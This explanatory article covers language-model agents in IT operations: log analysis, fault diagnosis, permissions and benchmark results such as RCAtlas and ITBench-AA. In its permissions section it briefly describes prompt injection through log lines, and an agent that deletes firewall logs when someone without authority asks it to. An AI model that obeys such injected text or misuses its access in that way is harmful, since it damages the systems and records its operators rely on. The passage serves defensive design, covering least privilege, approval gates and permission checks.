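# LLM agents in IT operations: log analysis, fault diagnosis and the risks of broad infrastructure access

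## Operations work, and what an agent does in it

IT operations is the work of keeping computer services running once people depend on them. The people who do it, often called site reliability engineers, monitor production systems (the ones in actual use, as opposed to test copies), respond when something fails, and change the systems so that they fail less often. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have built agents for this work out of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. An operations agent searches the data that production systems produce, looks for the cause of a failure, and in some installations fixes the problem. To be useful, it has to diagnose failures correctly. How much damage it can do depends mostly on what it has permission to change.

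### When a service fails

A large web service runs on hundreds or thousands of servers, and handling one customer's click may involve a dozen programs on different machines. A hypothetical online shop has 500 servers, 20 of which run the checkout program. At 14:02 the shop's engineers release version 42 of checkout to two of those 20. Every payment on those two servers fails, so about one purchase in ten fails.

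The response starts with an alert, an automatic message to the engineer on call. *Incident Management Guide*, a primer on Google's practice by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises companies to set alerts on symptoms that customers feel, such as failed purchases. Alerts on a machine's internal state correspond poorly to the harm users experience, and they tend to break when the software changes. With an alert based on symptoms, however, the engineer learns that checkout is failing but almost nothing about why.

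Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook for reliability engineers, advises that in a major outage "stopping the bleeding should be your first priority", although most people's instinct is to look for the cause. Engineers call this mitigation, which means ending or reducing the harm even if nobody yet understands the fault. In the shop it could mean sending customers to the 18 healthy servers, or putting version 41 back (a rollback). The chapter adds that responders should still save the logs for the investigation.

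In root cause analysis, engineers investigate a fault by repeatedly guessing at its cause and testing the guess. If a program cannot reach its database, for example, either the network between them has failed or the database is refusing connections. An engineer can check for refusal by logging in to the database with the program's own password. Sending a small test message to the database server checks the network, although a firewall may block the engineer's own computer and give a false result. Recent changes are a good place to start, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, but they are not always the cause. Google describes an application whose response time rose nearly tenfold on a Saturday, days after the last release, with only a brief spike in traffic and no trouble in other applications on the same infrastructure.

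Proving the cause of a failure is harder still, because several factors may cause it only in combination, and reproducing it in production may mean another outage. Engineers often have to settle for a probable cause. This makes it harder to grade an agent's diagnoses, since some real incidents have no known right answer.

Once the service has recovered, the engineers write a postmortem, an account of what happened and how people responded. Crume and colleagues say it should be free of blame and produce a list of repairs, which teams then schedule alongside their other work. In the shop, the rollback takes minutes, but correcting version 42 and adding a test that would have caught the fault may take days. They also say companies should automate parts of the response where they can, including root cause analysis and suggesting mitigations.

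### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data that a system emits about its own behaviour. The *Observability primer* in the documentation of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, describes three kinds.

A log consists of timestamped messages that a program writes as it runs. One line from the shop might read:

```
14:05:31 ERROR checkout-07 payment request timed out after 3000 ms order=88213
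```

A metric is a number that summarises a period of time, such as an error rate or the load on a processor:

```
checkout failures, 14:05: 10.1% of requests (usual level: 0.1%)
```

A trace follows a single request through the programs that handle it and shows how long each step took:

```
request 4f1a: shop page 3060 ms > checkout 3040 ms > payment call 3000 ms
```

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, describes gaps in logs, metrics and traces. Logs carry the most context, but each program words its messages differently. Metrics are easy to collect and compare, but different faults can produce the same curve. For example, a failure rate of 10.1% could result from a bad release, a broken network link or trouble at the payment company. Traces come closest to showing cause and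 effect, but most systems record only a sample of requests, and a trace breaks off wherever a program fails to pass on the request's identifier. Engineers therefore read telemetry together with records of recent changes, tickets, and runbooks (written procedures for known problems), some of which will be out of date.

### Why a model cannot simply read the logs

The shop's servers produce too many logs to give them all to a language model and ask what went wrong. If each of the 500 servers writes 50 lines a second, together they write 25,000 lines a second, or 2.16 billion a day. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 50 tokens a line, one day of logs comes to about 108 billion tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens at once could hold 20,000 lines, which is less than one second of the shop's output. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens,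 reading one day's logs once would cost $108,000.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, and their methods still apply. They narrow the search by time and by service, keep only the more serious messages, and group similar lines. The table continues the illustration, assuming that one line in a hundred is an error or a warning and that those lines take a dozen forms.

| What remains | Lines | Tokens |
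| --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 servers, one day | 2.16 billion | 108 billion |
| All 500 servers, ten minutes | 15 million | 750 million |
| The 20 checkout servers, ten minutes | 600,000 | 30 million |
| Errors and warnings only | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| One line for each form, with a count | 12 | 600 |

The last step uses log templates. A template keeps the constant words of a message and replaces the parts that vary, so the log line above becomes "payment request timed out after [number] ms order=[number]". Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed the use of language models in operations, give a real example from 2005 in which a line with a timestamp, a hardware location and several labels reduces to "instruction cache parity error corrected". A program can then count how often each template occurs and on which servers. Older tools for extracting templates relied on handwritten rules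 or small sets of training examples and did not work well on other systems. Language models work better on unfamiliar formats.

Every step in the table also discards information. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) note that the most diagnostic events are often rare or buried in routine messages. Suppose version 42 of checkout contains an outdated address for the payment service, and each server writes one informational line at start-up, "payment address set to pay-old". That line explains the incident, but a filter for errors would remove it, and a ranking by frequency would put it far below some 3,900 timeouts.

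So the model needs to be able to search the logs more than once. It writes a query in the log store's search language, receives a small result, and writes another query. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recommends the same approach for agents in general. It describes agents that keep short identifiers and fetch the data behind them only when they need it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*.

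### The agent's loop

Software monitored telemetry long before language models did, first with fixed thresholds and statistical alarms and later with machine learning, an approach the research firm Gartner named AIOps in 2016. Zhang and colleagues report that those machine-learning models had to be trained on one particular system, did one task each, and could lose much of their accuracy after even minor changes to that system. Language models work directly on free text and on unfamiliar systems. The number of papers Ma and colleagues collected was small before 2023 and rose sharply in 2024.

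A language model only generates text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In the shop, the harness gives the model the alert, instructions and a list of tools with descriptions. The model generates a tool call, such as a request for all changes to checkout since 13:00. The harness checks that the tool is on the permitted list, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows that version 42 went to servers 07 and 12 at 14:02. From this longer input, the model generates the next call, a count of error templates by server. The count shows that nearly all the timeouts come from those two machines.

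A third call might fetch the payment service's metrics, which look normal and are therefore evidence against an outage there. A fourth could search for log templates of any severity that appear on servers 07 and 12 but on none of the other 18. This search finds the line about the payment address. The model then generates a diagnosis and recommends a rollback.

Bilal and colleagues write the record of such a run as a sequence of pairs, E = ((τ₁, y₁), …, (τₙ, yₙ)), where each τ is a tool call with its arguments and each y is its output. They argue that evaluators should judge an agent on this record as well as on its final answer, because the record shows whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They also want hard limits on calls, tokens and time, with a human taking over the case when the agent reaches a limit. Without such limits, an agent can repeat the same plan indefinitely.

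Each query in the loop depends on the ones before it, which makes the loop flexible but also lets an early mistake mislead later queries. If the model misspells the name of a service, the log store may return zero lines, the same result as a search for errors in a healthy service. If the first guess is wrong, later queries may keep collecting material that fits it. Bilal and colleagues call the result narrative drift, a coherent explanation only loosely connected to the system under investigation. Their remedy is to make the agent cite tool outputs, look for contrary evidence and pass the case on when doubt remains.

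### Reading, proposing and making a change

The shop's investigation didn't require the agent to change anything, but the rollback does, and there are three ways to arrange it. If the agent has only read access, it reports its diagnosis and an engineer performs the rollback. If the agent may propose changes, it drafts the rollback ("return checkout-07 and checkout-12 to version 41"), which waits until a person or a separate program approves it. If the agent may execute changes, it can have the harness carry out the rollback. Companies divide this range into finer levels, and Google has its own scale of autonomy levels.

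Read access is the least risky of these, but a wrong diagnosis still wastes time during an outage and can lead engineers to investigate a healthy component. Logs may also contain customers' data or passwords that a program wrote to them by mistake. If an agent can also make changes, acting on a wrong diagnosis can cause a second outage.

For this reason, Bilal and colleagues put a gate, a check that runs outside the model, between proposal and execution. The gate takes the proposed action, the evidence so far, the company's policy and a list of conditions that must always hold, and returns "allow" or "deny". An approved change goes to a few machines first and is reversed automatically if the metrics worsen. Even a correct gate covers only the conditions that someone wrote down, and it can approve a harmful change if the evidence is out of date.

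The scheme is a proposal, and practice lags behind it. In literature up to August 2026, Bilal and colleagues found 13 operational systems that researchers had evaluated directly. Eight were read-only. The other five could propose changes or carry them out within narrow limits. Four of those five executed changes, mostly in test environments. No evaluation covered the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Companies may well run more capable agents that they have not described in public, so the count may not reflect industry practice.

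### Permissions, and the confused deputy

An agent in production has an account, as employees and ordinary programs do, and the permissions attached to that account determine what it can do. Saltzer and Schroeder's classic tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguishes permission to read from permission to write, and calls the holder of permissions a principal, the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles. In the shop, a "log reader" role might allow searches of the logs, while a "checkout deployer" role lets its holder change the version on the 20 checkout servers. To use an account, a person or program presents a credential, such as a password, key or token. In most systems, anyone who obtains a copy of the credential can do whatever its owner can.

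Least privilege is the rule that each person or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. It limits the blast radius, which is how much of a system one action or one stolen credential can damage. The worst mistake the shop's agent can make with the deployer role is to stop all purchases, but with an administrator's credential for all 500 servers it could take down the entire shop and perhaps the backups too.

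*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the rule to agents. Every agent should have its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other agents. Its credentials should expire when the job is complete, and it should have no write access to logs. A human should approve actions that could do serious harm if they are wrong, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. The agencies add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

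This advice is hard to follow in operations. Nobody can list exactly which permissions the next incident will require, because nobody knows which component will fail, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs during an incident is of little help. That pushes companies towards granting broad access. But the agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would exclude most repairs to a production system.

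Broad permissions are dangerous even if the agent makes no mistake and nobody steals its credential. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that gave this problem its name. In the 1970s, Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

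A program with broad access rights becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks those rights induces it to use them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which authority it was using. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a modern example, in which an agent that installs security patches has write access across a company's file systems. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the company loses its record of who had been trying to get in.

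An operations agent is more exposed than the compiler was, because the engineer's request, the runbook and the log lines all reach the model as text in one input. Someone without an account may be able to influence that text, for example by sending a web request that a server copies into its log (a form of prompt injection). Least privilege reduces the damage, but the agent can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it has. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to its statistics file, the bills would have survived, but Hardy points out that the statistics file needed protection too, because a user could still have named it and made the compiler overwrite it. His solution was to tie each permission to the purpose it was granted for, so that the compiler would write debugging output using only permissions the user had given it. The equivalent for an agent is to check each tool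 call against both the agent's permissions and those of the person who asked for it.

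## A test on 90 failures: letting the model investigate freely

A wrong diagnosis can prolong an outage or cause a second one, so agents' accuracy matters. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 diagnostic methods on the same 90 failures. Five were published agents whose designers had written part of the investigation in advance. Three others gave a language model the data and left the reasoning to it. Those three named the faulty component first in 65–77% of cases, compared with 16–53% for the published agents.

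### The cases and the scoring

The benchmark, RCAtlas, draws on eight public collections of failures in microservice applications, which consist of many small programs that call one another over a network. The applications run on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs in small units called pods and spreads the pods across servers called nodes. Several identical pods can share one name, called a service, and a call to that name may reach any of them. Researchers, competition organisers or engineers running drills caused the failures deliberately, for example by overloading a processor, so the correct diagnosis is known for each case.

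The collections hold 2,359 cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 of them and rejected 194. The most common reasons were signs of trouble before the fault began (69 cases), no evidence of the fault in the telemetry (56), incomplete data (38) and a fault that started too late in the recorded window (37). They picked 90 of the remaining 348 to cover a wide range of systems and ten classes of fault. They deleted the log lines and pods of the tools that had injected the faults, because these would have revealed the answers.

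For each case, a method receives the period of the failure, an earlier period without the failure, and a list of every component that could be at fault. The list includes which component calls which and which pod runs on which node. The method also receives between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of telemetry, but not the fault type. All 90 cases have metrics, 76 have logs, 70 have traces, and 17 also have Kubernetes' records of events such as restarts.

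The method returns a ranked list of suspects. The main score, PR@1, looks only at the first name:

PR@1 = (cases whose first answer is a root cause) ÷ 90

Of the 90 correct answers, or labels, 59 name a service, 20 name a pod and 11 name a node. An answer may be more specific than the label, so naming a pod that belongs to the cart service is correct when the label is "cart". Naming only the service counts as wrong when the label is a particular pod, as does giving no answer. Picking a component at random would be right 5.5% of the time.

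### What each method does

Bi and colleagues call their three unscripted methods simple harnesses. In the one-shot method, the model gets a single package of evidence and no tools, and must answer from that. Fixed rules build the package by keeping the metrics that changed, grouping log lines into templates and summarising the traces minute by minute. The SQL agent queries the raw telemetry in SQL, the standard database language, and is limited to 100 calls. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets a folder of data, a description of the task and six rules, including a ban on network access and a one-hour limit. It writes and runs its own analysis programs.

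The published agents divide the work between the model and a fixed program in different ways:

- Flow-of-Action (FoA) matches the incident to one of 12 standard operating procedures and follows its steps.
- mABC walks along the chain of calls from an alert, with several models in assigned roles voting on the answer.
- RCA-Agent has a controller that plans without ever seeing the data, and an executor that writes code and reports back in summaries.
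- RCAgent combines a main model with expert sub-agents and compulsory summaries.
- DecompRCA has its program choose up to 15 suspects, which the model then puts in order.

Bi and colleagues used the released code for mABC and RCA-Agent, with repairs, and rebuilt the other three from their papers. The remaining seven methods use statistics or causal graphs rather than language models.

### A service that stopped receiving calls

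One failure shows how these designs can lead to different answers. In a demo online shop, the frontend calls cart, and cart calls inventory to check stock. The inventory service stopped pointing to any pods, so cart's calls failed. Inventory logged no errors because no calls were reaching it. The symptoms appeared in cart, where the error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%.

The logs of one cart pod contained the clue:

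| Message in the cart log | Lines before the fault | Lines during the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call to inventory failed, connection refused | 43 | 609 |
| Stock received for a product | 3,205 | 0 |

The refusals had also occurred 43 times before the fault, so finding one would prove little. Their increase is informative, especially as successful stock checks also disappeared entirely.

Every method in this comparison that needed a language model used GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. The one-shot method received 136 items of evidence, including the refusal counts, and named inventory in all three attempts.

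The SQL agent reached the same answer in 31 steps. It first listed the tables, then counted failing calls by service, which pointed to cart. Next it searched the logs for error words and found 1,291 lines in which inventory had refused a connection from cart. Although the errors were in cart, the agent checked inventory's traffic before answering and found that requests had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to 109 and then to none. It then checked inventory's own logs and its position in the system, correcting a faulty query in the process, and submitted inventory as its answer.

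Codex needed seven commands. In the third, it ran a program it had written to compare every metric of every component before and during the fault. The output ranked cart's error rate first and also showed the refused connections. Codex then compared the records of inventory, cart and the frontend, and read the log lines from the two minutes around the start of the failure. Inventory was still serving requests at 01:59:22, and cart's calls were being refused at 01:59:23.

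FoA never read those lines. The model described the problem as a "microservice incident", which matched a generic procedure with no step for reading logs. After one round, FoA judged the search complete and accepted cart as the root cause. Four of the 12 procedures include logs, but FoA could not take that step while following the generic one.

mABC failed for another reason. It started at the shop's entry point and examined the calls that each component received at 02:03. Cart was still receiving one call, which failed, so mABC stopped there. It never compared inventory's traffic with earlier traffic, and a component that receives no calls has no failing calls to find.

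The statistical method NSigma measures how unusual a reading is by its z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the reading during the fault, μ the average before it and σ the usual spread. Suppose inventory normally receives 1,450 requests a minute, with a spread of 50. When requests fall to zero, z is −29, which is extremely unusual. But NSigma ranks metrics from the largest positive score down, so a collapse goes to the bottom of the list. In the actual case, inventory's request count came 372nd out of 373 metrics. Ignoring the minus sign would have turned it into a strong signal.

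### Results by method and component

The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over three mid-tier models: Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. NSigma was the best of the seven methods without a language model, and RCD, which is designed to learn a causal graph from the metrics, was the worst.

| Method | All 90 | Services (59) | Pods (20) | Nodes (11) |
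| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 77.2 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 63.6 |
| SQL agent | 72.8 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 52.5 |
| One-shot | 65.3 | 72.5 | 52.8 | 49.5 |
| FoA | 53.3 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 27.3 |
| RCAgent | 49.3 | 59.3 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| RCA-Agent | 43.3 | 48.6 | 30.0 | 39.4 |
| DecompRCA | 28.5 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| mABC | 15.6 | 21.2 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| NSigma | 38.9 | 33.9 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
| RCD | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 15.2 |
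| Random choice | 5.5 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Codex's lead over the SQL agent is smaller than the averages suggest, because Bi and colleagues did not run Codex on Haiku. Its average covers only Luna and Flash, and Flash was the strongest of the three models with the simple harnesses. On Luna, Codex and the SQL agent are almost level, at 68.9% and 68.5%. Both beat the best published agent by 14 to 24 points on every model where the comparison exists, which is too much for the choice of 90 cases to explain. One-shot's six-point lead on Luna, however, could be chance.

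Methods that used a language model did worse on pods and nodes than on services. When a node was at fault, the simple agents mentioned it in 85–90% of runs but mostly blamed a pod or service running on it. An engineer who restarted that pod would leave the failing server in place. However, there were only 11 node cases, so each one moves the score by nine percentage points.

NSigma was better at pods than at services, because a pod's overload shows up in its own metrics. In the 34 cases of exhausted resources, it found 62% of the causes, close to the 65% that one-shot found on Luna. In the 33 cases involving errors, outages, bad configuration or broken network links, NSigma found only 15%, while the SQL agent and Codex reached 67% on Luna. The evidence in those cases is mostly in logs, traces and events, which NSigma doesn't read. A company whose failures are mainly overloads would therefore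 gain much less from a language model than you would expect from the overall figures.

### Does the freedom explain the difference?

Bi and colleagues think that fixing the investigation in advance makes a method skip decisive evidence. To measure how much each method fixes, they calculated the share of its model calls that its program makes regardless of what the model decides. The share is zero for the simple harnesses. Among the published agents, it is highest for DecompRCA (1.00), followed by FoA (0.51), RCAgent (0.35), RCA-Agent (0.29) and mABC (at least 0.10).

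This share separates the simple harnesses from the published agents, but it doesn't predict accuracy among the five published agents, where FoA has the second-highest share and the best accuracy. One-shot is also an awkward case. Its share is counted as zero because its model receives the whole task, even though rules choose everything the model reads. DecompRCA also calls its model only once, but the 15 suspects it passes to the model include the true cause in 57.8% of cases, so even a perfect model could not have exceeded that accuracy. The contrast suggests that discarding suspects too early reduces accuracy more than a lack of tools does.

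FoA was also at a disadvantage. It uses the type of fault to select a procedure, and its designers assumed that an alert would state that type. Bi and colleagues withheld it because it would help reveal the answer, and Luna fell back on the generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. Even so, FoA beat Codex by 72.2% to 66.7% on the 12 cases from RCA-100, the collection that contains the inventory failure. The inventory case clearly shows how a fixed procedure can fail, but it can't account for the whole gap. Bi and colleagues have not tested the explanation directly, which would require removing the fixed steps from one agent and running it again.

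Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, came closer to such a test by changing only the agent's tools and keeping the data and the agent's loop the same. When the model Qwen3.7-Plus had to write all its own analysis in Python, it named the right service first in 85.4% of 375 cases. With ready-made diagnostic tools that return ranked suspects, it did so in 82.8% of cases and took less than half the time. The agent could reject the tools' suggestions, and it sometimes rejected a correct one after looking at more evidence. The ready-made tools lowered accuracy only slightly, perhaps because the model didn't have to follow them. Bi and colleagues likewise propose giving the model written procedures as optional guidance.

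An independent study also supports the main comparison. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, tested general coding agents (Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) against RCA-Agent and mABC with four models on two collections. The general agents averaged 36.1%, RCA-Agent 17.9% and mABC 5.6%. These figures are lower partly because the scoring was stricter. Where the labels included the fault's type and starting time, the answer had to get those right as well.

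The advantage depended on the collection. RCA-Agent was designed for OpenRCA, where it beat the general agent with two of the four models. On RCAEval it dropped to 5.1%, while the general agents averaged 38.0%. A hand-crafted agent may therefore be competitive on the systems it was designed for but do badly on others.

### The same cases, three times

A language model can investigate the same failure differently each time. Bi and colleagues ran Codex with Luna three times on the 90 cases, changing nothing between runs, and it answered 56, 62 and 68 correctly (62%, 69% and 76%). Anyone comparing two methods from one run of each could easily pick the worse one.

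Results on individual cases varied between runs more than the averages show. The SQL agent and Codex, when run with Luna, each solved about 85% of the cases in at least one of three runs, but only about half in all three. In roughly a third of cases, then, the agent found the correct diagnosis in some runs but not in others. One-shot varied about as much, but it missed 26% of cases in all three runs, compared with 14–16% for the agents that could search again.

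With GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, Codex scored between 86.7% and 87.8%, a difference of one case. The share of cases whose result changed between runs fell from about a third to 7–8%. The share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, so the stronger model helped mainly by finding the same answers more consistently.

Part of the variation begins with the first few searches. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 120 bugs in distributed systems, and some repeated runs on the same bug began by reading different source files. When the evidence is weak, the starting point can determine which explanation the agent tries to support. This measurement covers only where each search began, so it doesn't show how many of these differences led to wrong answers.

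Choosing a better model helped more than letting the same model reason for longer. Replacing Luna with Sol raised the scores of Codex and the SQL agent by 14 to 18 points, even though Sol made fewer calls and looked at fewer components. Raising the reasoning setting on the same model added 2 to 4 points, but the runs used more queries and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

### Cost per diagnosis

The next table shows some of the combinations Bi and colleagues priced, using one run of each. "High effort" means the researchers raised the model's reasoning setting.

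| Model and harness | Correct first answers | Cost per case | Time per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna, Codex | 68.9% | $0.009 | 69 seconds |
| Flash, Codex | 85.6% | $0.055 | 574 seconds |
| Sol, SQL agent | 85.6% | $0.083 | 45 seconds |
| Sol, Codex | 86.7% | $0.149 | 105 seconds |
| Sol, Codex, high effort | 88.9% | $0.26 | 277 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex, high effort | 86.7% | $1.32 | 216 seconds |

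The best run in the study got 80 of the 90 cases right, or 88.9%. Sol at its normal setting got 78 or 79 with the same harness, so the extra money and time gained one or two cases, which could be luck. The SQL agent's 85.6% with Sol was also the best of its three runs, which averaged 84.1%. During an outage, an answer in 45 seconds may still be more useful to an engineer than a few points of accuracy.

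Investigating in many steps can be cheaper than sending everything at once. With Luna, the one-shot method used about 236,000 input tokens per case and cost 5.2 cents, while the SQL agent used 381,000 and cost 1.1 cents. Each of the agent's calls repeats the conversation so far, and providers charge much less for text they have just processed and stored, which made up about 90% of the agent's input.

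For each published agent that was more accurate than NSigma, at least one simple harness beat the agent's accuracy at no extra cost, and at least one beat it without taking longer.

### Easy answers in older datasets

High scores on this kind of test can be misleading if the cases are easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a deliberately crude program called SimpleRCA. It raises an alert when a metric crosses a threshold, requests slow down sharply or error words become more frequent, then identifies the service with the most alerts as the cause. On one collection of failures in a train-ticket application, SimpleRCA found 93% of the causes, against 87% for the specialised method published with the data. It was outperformed on others, for example by 99% to 81% on a collection where the test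 cases closely resembled the training cases.

Fang and colleagues found out why such a simple rule worked. In 68% of 737 older cases, only the faulty service showed strong symptoms, so picking the service with the strongest symptoms gave the right answer. In another 18%, no service showed strong symptoms, which makes a case hard for any method. Real failures often spread, leaving the worst symptoms somewhere other than the cause. The team then injected 9,152 faults into a larger system and kept the 1,430 that users would have noticed. Eleven published methods averaged 21% on this set, and the best reached 37%.

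A method can even score well without looking at the failure. Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, examined a part of RCAEval in which faults hit only five services in each system. A program that had learned those five names from the training cases, and read no telemetry, ranked the faulty service in its top five in 99.7% of the test cases. Its score collapsed on a system it had not seen, where the names were useless. Luo and colleagues' 375 cases come from the same part of RCAEval, but their agents had no training cases from which to learn the names.

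Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) tested 16 methods that do not use language models on three families of benchmarks. On several systems, a simple rule or a basic method supplied with the benchmark beat every published method. BARO, a published method, ranked the right service first in 73.6% of cases from a demonstration shop, but in only 14.4% of a newer set of failures from the same shop. The newer data included disk activity, and BARO named the database's disk as the cause in 77 of the 90 cases, whatever the fault.

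RCAtlas takes 27 of its 90 cases from RCAEval, and these were among the easiest for the simple harnesses. Codex got 90.1% of them right. Recalculating the averages without them lowers Codex from 77% to about 72%, FoA from 53% to 48% and NSigma from 39% to 30%, but the order stays the same. SimpleRCA, the crude program from Fang and colleagues, reached only 33.3% on the full set, so counting alerts is not enough to do well on RCAtlas.

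### How far this carries over to real outages

RCAtlas leaves out some of the work an on-call engineer has to do. The method starts with the time of the failure and a complete list of candidate causes, and 87 of the 90 cases have a single root cause. ITBench-AA, a separate test on Kubernetes incidents, requires models to name every cause. Screening also removed cases with no visible evidence or with earlier problems, both of which occur in production. PR@1 checks only the name, so a correct answer gets full credit even if it was reached without evidence.

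*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) grades research on operations agents by the kind of evidence it provides. In its scheme, a test on injected faults can show that one method is more accurate than another, but not how either behaves when systems fail on their own. To show that an agent improves operations, a company would need a controlled trial in production that measured recovery and harmful side effects.

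Bi and colleagues lacked the budget to test the leading Claude models (Fable and Opus) or Google's Gemini Argon, and Codex was the only coding agent in the study. More capable models might do better, but this test may have little room to show it. Flash, Sol and Astra all scored 86–87% with Codex at the settings used for the main comparison, and at least three of the 90 cases have data flaws that may make them unsolvable, such as a fault that left almost no trace.

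Results may be much worse on a company's own systems. Huang and colleagues also tested general agents on failures from an unnamed cloud provider's production systems, where the provider's engineers had confirmed the causes. Six combinations of model and agent were correct 24% of the time on average.

They attribute such failures mainly to a lack of local knowledge and give an example from one of the public collections. A telecom system slowed down at about 02:15. The agent found the right period but blamed a server whose count of network errors had jumped more than any other metric. That counter was always erratic under load, so an engineer who knew the system would have ignored it. The real cause was an overloaded processor in another component, where the change was smaller but started from almost nothing.

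To supply this knowledge, Huang and colleagues built OpsHarness, a layer of software around a general agent. After each incident, an engineer enters the confirmed cause. OpsHarness compares successful and failed investigations, turns the differences into rules and tools, and keeps a change only if it helps on the cases it came from without lowering accuracy on separate ones. With this layer, accuracy on the cloud provider's failures rose from 24% to 74%. In an experiment on the public collections, agents that learned without the check on separate cases ended at 33%, below the 43% of agents that did not learn. After several network faults in a row, one of the agents without the check adopted a rule that made it blame the network for processor and memory problems it had previously diagnosed correctly.

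## A test on 59 Kubernetes incidents: naming every cause

On RCAtlas, an agent gets full credit if the first name on its list is right, whatever else is on the list. But if two things broke, fixing one may not end the outage, and engineers have to check a healthy component for every wrong name. *ITBench-AA* (2026), by Artificial Analysis and IBM, is a stricter test that deducts points for missing a cause and for naming a wrong one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs it. The best score was 47% when the test launched in May 2026 and 56% by late November.

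### What the agent gets and what it must return

The incidents come from ITBench, a collection of IT tasks for agents that IBM released in 2025. At the time, agents resolved only 11.4% of its incidents, as Jha and colleagues reported in *ITBench* (2025). ITBench-AA uses 40 publicly released incidents and 19 that IBM has not published, which developers are much less likely to have used to train a model.

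IBM's researchers created each incident by breaking something in an application running on a Kubernetes test system, then saved a snapshot of the data. Each snapshot contains alerts, metrics, logs, traces, Kubernetes events and the application's layout, along with Kubernetes objects, the records in which Kubernetes keeps its settings. The cause of an incident can be an object that describes a running program, but it can also be a network policy (a rule about which traffic may pass) or a resource quota (a cap on memory or processor use).

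The model works in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' harness, which gives it one tool for running shell commands on the files and another for submitting its answer. It has up to 100 turns and attempts every incident three times. The answer lists objects, with reasoning and evidence for each.

In one public incident, requests to an online shop's frontend fail. The alerts show when the trouble began, and the traces and logs narrow it down to traffic reaching the frontend. The correct answer is a network policy called "frontend-block-all-ports", which appears in the object definitions, so an agent that stops investigating at the frontend has found only the symptom.

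The agent is told to name the smallest set of independent causes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prints the instructions in full, including an "irreducibility test", which says the agent should leave out any object whose failure another object on the list fully explains. For example, if a memory quota runs out, so Kubernetes can't start new pods and the advertising service slows down, the agent should list only the quota.

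### How the scoring works

The score for one attempt is called precision at full recall:

score = 0, if the answer misses any true cause

score = (true causes named) ÷ (all objects named), otherwise

Suppose a shop has two independent faults. A memory quota has run out, so checkout can't start new pods, and a network policy blocks the payment service. The table compares the scores for several answers with the credit they would get under PR@1, the rule used on RCAtlas, which counts only the first name in an answer.

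| Answer, in order | ITBench-AA score | PR@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| quota, policy | 1.00 | 1 |
| quota, policy, checkout | 0.67 | 1 |
| checkout, quota, policy | 0.67 | 0 |
| quota | 0 | 1 |
| quota, checkout, frontend | 0 | 1 |

Missing a cause lowers the score more than adding a wrong one. Suppose an agent is certain of k causes and is considering another candidate, which has probability p of being a true cause. Its expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the candidate out and p + (1 − p) × k/(k + 1) if it includes it. Including the candidate is better whenever p is greater than 1/(k + 2). With one certain cause, the agent should name a second if it is more than one-third likely to be a true cause.

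A pod and the deployment that manages it count as one answer, so an agent doesn't lose points for naming one instead of the other. A language model, GPT-5.5, matches the submitted names to the official ones, and a fixed formula then calculates the score. The agent's reasoning and evidence don't affect the result, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful diagnosis that names the same causes.

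### Results, and the cost of looking too long

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per incident. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%, while Google's Gemma 4 31B took 58 and scored 37%. Gemma cost $0.14 per incident and Gemini cost $2.23. Opus 4.7 was the most expensive, at $5.38.

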